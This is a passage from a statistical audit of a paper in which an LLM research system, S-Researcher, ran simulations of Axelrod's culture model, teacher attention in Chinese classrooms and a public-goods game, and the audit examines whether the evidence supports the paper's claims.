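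Even a finished run might not preserve any diversity. Axtell and colleagues point out that several cultures can last only if completely different neighbours have zero chance of interacting. Otherwise, one culture eventually takes over. S-Researcher's report claims that interaction stops once cultures are too far apart, but the paper says only that similar neighbours are more likely to interact, and an LLM that chooses its own contacts may sometimes choose a completely different neighbour. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites earlier work in which networks of LLMs reached consensus, and fragmented only after researchers induced confirmation bias.

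The LLMs may also really have stopped changing, for reasons unrelated to Axelrod's mechanism. *Decoupling Openness and Connectivity* (2025) ran a related simulation with ten values per feature. After 50 steps, the average share of the most common value was 0.279 when the prompt described participants as conservative and 0.437 when it described them as open to new experiences. Its prompts also told participants that they were in a simulation based on Axelrod's model. This doesn't show that S-Researcher's prompts did the same, but without seeing them nobody can confirm that its participants had no theory to follow.

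An auditor could settle most of this with a few more simulation runs. Axelrod's sample run took eleven seconds on a Macintosh Quadra 700, so running his rule on S-Researcher's starting profiles for 10,000 events would take almost no time today. The auditor could then compare the two simulations after the same number of events. The LLM version should run until its cultures stop changing. Axtell and colleagues also suggest a less demanding standard, that two models show the same relationships among their results. To apply it, S-Researcher could repeat its study with 15 values per feature instead of five. If its participants follow Axelrod's theory, far more regions should survive.

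The study supports only the claim that, in three runs with one unnamed LLM, neighbours became more alike over 100 rounds and many cultures still existed when the runs stopped. This exploratory result about a simulation doesn't confirm Axelrod's theory, and the study contains no data about people.

### Teachers: three weak correlations

For the second study, S-Researcher proposed three explanations of which pupils get a teacher's attention. Under the Expression hypothesis, pupils who communicate well get it, under Merit those with good marks, and under Elite those from families of high socioeconomic status. The system built each hypothesis into a separate simulation of 221 classes with about 25 pupils each, using pupil profiles from the China Education Panel Survey (CEPS). It then ranked pupils by the attention they received in the simulation and compared the ranking with the attention recorded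 in the survey.

The comparison used Spearman's ρ, a correlation between two rankings that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Its square is the share of variation that the rankings have in common. The third row of the table shows the approximate chance, calculated from ρ, of putting two randomly chosen pupils in the right order. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Expression | Merit | Elite |
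|---|---|---|---|
| Reported ρ | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.113 |
| Shared variation | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Pairs of pupils in the right order | 55% | 54% | 54% |

The winning hypothesis therefore leaves almost 98% of the variation unexplained and explains less than one percentage point more than the next best. Survey answers about attention are noisy, so no simulation could explain close to 100% of the variation, but the same paper contains a better benchmark.

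Wang and colleagues also ran a regression on the CEPS data, in which pupils' communicative ability explained 12.1% of the variation in attention, equivalent to a correlation of √0.121 = 0.35. Ranking pupils by communicative ability, with no simulation, would thus match the survey more than twice as well as the Expression simulation did. That simulation started from the same pupils' profiles, so it lost most of the useful information in them by the time the simulated teacher made its choices.

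The paper gives the typical size of the prediction error as a second measure of fit: 0.846 for Expression, 0.862 for Merit and 0.865 for Elite. These numbers add nothing new. When simulated and real scores have the same average and the same standard deviation *s*, the error depends only on the correlation:

error = *s* × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

With *s* = 0.65, this formula reproduces all three printed errors to within 0.001. If 0.65 is the standard deviation of attention in the survey, guessing the average for every pupil would give an error of 0.65, smaller than that of any of the three simulations.

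### Teachers: is the winner really ahead?

Wang and colleagues describe Expression's lead over Merit as significant but report no test. An approximate one is possible. For small correlations, the standard error of the difference between them is about

√(2 × (1 − *c*) × *D* ÷ *n*).

Here *n* is the number of pupils and *c* is the correlation between the two simulated rankings, which is needed because both simulations use the same pupils. *D* adjusts for similarity between pupils in the same class. If classes have 25 pupils and 5% of the relevant variation is between classes, *D* is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The paper gives neither *c* nor *D*, so the table shows the p-value for the 0.030 difference under several assumptions about them.

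| Correlation between the two simulated rankings | Pupils independent (*D* = 1) | Pupils grouped in classes (*D* = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |

Expression's lead may or may not exceed sampling error. If S-Researcher ranked pupils only within their own class, the grouping of pupils into classes would matter less than the last column suggests. The proper test is to draw 221 classes at random with replacement, recompute both correlations, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how often Expression stays ahead. Merit and Elite differ by only 0.009, which is not significant even under the most favourable assumptions in the table.

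The order of the three hypotheses did not change after the fifth of 30 rounds, which the paper cites as a sign of high reproducibility. But every round used the same 5,525 pupils, so the later rounds are no evidence that the order would hold in other schools.

### Teachers: a regression on the same survey

The CEPS regression uses the same pupils and the same record of attention that the simulations had just been scored against, so it isn't independent support for the simulation, although Wang and colleagues call it that. The Expression simulation directs attention to communicative pupils. If communicative pupils receive more attention in the survey, which is what the regression measures, that simulation will tend to match the survey best. The regression therefore explains why Expression matched best. Independent support would require another survey, or classes that the comparison had left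 out.

The regression's own figures are also hard to reconcile.

| | Communicative ability | Academic achievement | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported standardised coefficient | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Coefficient squared | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Reported *R*² (share of variation explained) | 12.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Correlation implied by *R*² | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

In a regression with a single standardised cause, *R*² is the square of the coefficient. The printed values fit this rule for communicative ability but are off by a factor of about five for the other two causes. The coefficients may come from one regression with all three causes and the *R*² values from three separate ones, which would produce roughly this pattern, but the paper doesn't specify. It also states that communicative ability explains about 20 times more variation than the other two. The printed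 *R*² values give a ratio of 20 for achievement and 30 for socioeconomic status.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem with the simulations. If simulated teachers in the Merit version had given attention based only on achievement, plus some random noise, the simulation would be expected to score no higher than about 0.08, which is the correlation between achievement and attention in the survey. It scored 0.122. The Elite version scored 0.113, against a ceiling of about 0.06. Something else in the profiles that correlates with attention must have influenced both versions. Communicative ability is the obvious candidate, since pupils who speak up may get noticed under any of the three rules. The rank correlations and the regression aren't perfectly comparable, but the gaps are large enough to doubt that the three simulations isolated three different mechanisms.

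An auditor could test this by correlating the simulated teachers' attention with all three traits in each version. If the Merit teachers favour talkative pupils almost as much as the Expression teachers do, the comparison did not cleanly separate the hypotheses.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a simulation, unlike a regression, can show attention building up round by round. That would be valuable if the process were realistic. In the survey, 16.6% of pupils who got little attention in the first wave got a lot in the second. In the simulation, 1.8% moved from low to high between the early and late rounds. Wang and colleagues disclose this difference, and the two periods are not equivalent, since nobody knows how much school time a simulated round represents. But that uncertainty also means the simulated process has no demonstrated link to how attention changes in real classrooms.

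The study supports only the survey finding that pupils with higher communicative ability received more teacher attention and that the other two traits mattered much less. The regression establishes this without any simulation. It doesn't establish the direction of cause, because teacher attention may also make pupils more confident speakers. The paper also doesn't state who rated the pupils. If pupils reported both their own ability and the attention they got, those who answer positively to everything would inflate the association.

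### Public goods: an experiment with people

The third study is the only one with new human data. Four players each have ten tokens and decide how many to put in a shared fund. The fund grows by 60% and the players divide it equally, so for each token contributed, the giver loses 0.6 tokens and every other player gains 0.4. A leader goes first and gives two, five or eight tokens, either voluntarily or because the rules require it, which makes six conditions. Followers see both the amount and whether the leader had a choice.

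Simulated followers gave more when the leader gave more. They also gave more when the leader had been forced to contribute, and this held at all three contribution levels. Wang and colleagues had not expected the second pattern, but they found both again when they ran the same game with 120 people.

This is the strongest check in the three studies because the human experiment used the same design and outcome measure as the simulation and could have contradicted it. The idea that followers copy generous leaders already has its own research literature, so an LLM could have learned it from its training text. The effect of force is stronger evidence because it was surprising and people then behaved in the same direction. It would be stronger still if the researchers had registered the prediction before collecting the human data, but the paper doesn't indicate whether they did.

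### Public goods: what the correlation of 0.915 shows

The headline figure is a correlation of 0.915 between simulated and human contributions. Although hundreds of simulated followers and 120 people took part, the correlation compares only six pairs of averages, one for each condition. The usual way to get an interval is to transform the correlation, add and subtract 1.96 ÷ √(6 − 3), and transform back:

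½ × ln(1.915 ÷ 0.085) = 1.557

1.557 ± 1.132 = 0.426 to 2.689

which converts back to a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.99. This is only a rough guide, because the method assumes randomly sampled points and the researchers chose these six conditions. Adding simulated followers would not narrow the interval.

A high correlation is also easy to get in this design. The leader's contribution varies from two tokens to eight, and any method that predicts higher contributions after a generous leader will do well. The simplest such method is a rule that followers give exactly what the leader gave. The paper's estimates for people are 0.491 for the leader's amount and 0.251 for force. If these are standardised and simply add up, the leader's amount accounts for

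0.491² ÷ (0.491² + 0.251²) = 79%

of the variation among the six human averages. The copying rule would therefore have a correlation of √0.79 = 0.89 with them. The LLM's 0.915 is barely better than a rule that ignores the leader's intention, which was half of the research question.

A more informative comparison would hold the leader's amount constant. At each of the three levels, an auditor can subtract the average contribution after a voluntary leader from the average after a forced one, then compare the simulated gaps with the human gaps. The copying rule predicts gaps of zero, so it could no longer score well.

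### Public goods: intention and variation

The estimated effects of amount and force show how the simulation differs from people.

| | Simulated followers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the leader's amount | 0.794 | 0.491 |
| Effect of force | 0.104 | 0.251 |
| Effect of force relative to amount | 13% | 51% |

In people, whether the leader had a choice mattered about half as much as the amount, but in the simulation it mattered only about an eighth as much. The discussion section still describes the main effect sizes as a quantitative match and cites the correlation of 0.915 in support, although a correlation doesn't measure the size of effects.

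The paper doesn't give units for these estimates, but they are probably standardised. If 0.251 meant a quarter of a token, it could be significant with 120 people only if contributions had a standard deviation below about 0.7 tokens, which would be remarkably little variation for choices between zero and ten. If the estimates are standardised and the 120 people are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the human effect of force is about 0.10 to 0.40, which just includes the simulated effect of 0.104. So the experiment provides good evidence that force raises contributions but only suggestive evidence that people are more sensitive to it than the LLM. People and the LLM differ much more clearly in their response to the amount.

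Even that interval may be too narrow. The game has groups of four and the human experiment had three rounds, so people who saw each other's contributions could have influenced one another. With 120 people, there were only about 20 per condition. The paper doesn't report how many were followers, whether the leaders were real, or how the researchers recruited and paid anyone.

Simulated participants differed from people most in how much their responses varied. Wang and colleagues write that the variation was 20 to 300 times smaller among simulated participants. If they mean the variance, the standard deviation was 4.5 to 17 times smaller. The simulated followers' standard deviation would then be between 0.14 and 0.56 tokens in a condition where people's was 2.5. Such a group would contain hardly any free riders, who give nothing and benefit from others' contributions, and hardly any unusually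 generous players. A researcher could not use it to study how a few free riders undermine cooperation. Low variation also inflates standardised effects, so the figure of 0.794 doesn't prove that simulated followers reacted more strongly in tokens. Because of the missing variation, Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend human participants for research on intentions, extreme behaviour or differences between people.

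### Public goods: the proposed explanation

S-Researcher was supposed to find a mechanism, and it explains the effect of force as a penalty for bad intentions. Followers may see a leader who voluntarily gives too little as selfish and give less in response, but they may not blame a leader who had no choice.

If that explanation is right, blame should be greatest when the leader chooses to give two tokens out of ten and should shrink when the leader chooses to give eight, which few people would call selfish. The gap between forced and voluntary leaders should therefore be widest at the lowest contribution. In the human experiment, it widened at the medium and high levels instead. The human results confirmed the direction of the effect but were evidence against the explanation.

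Other explanations fit the human pattern better. Followers may treat a required contribution of eight tokens as a sign of how much everyone is expected to give, or they may feel less need to give when a generous volunteer has already helped the group. Both are guesses, and neither appears in the paper. An experiment could separate them by telling followers that the requirement applies only to the leader. If the gap then disappears, followers had probably thought the requirement applied to them too.

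Of the three studies, this one has the strongest claim left after the audit. In a game with 120 people, followers gave more after larger contributions by the leader and more when the leader had been forced to give. A simulation with one unnamed LLM showed both effects in the same direction. The evidence that people behave this way comes from the human experiment. The simulation's role was to suggest an effect worth testing, and the cause of that effect is still unknown.
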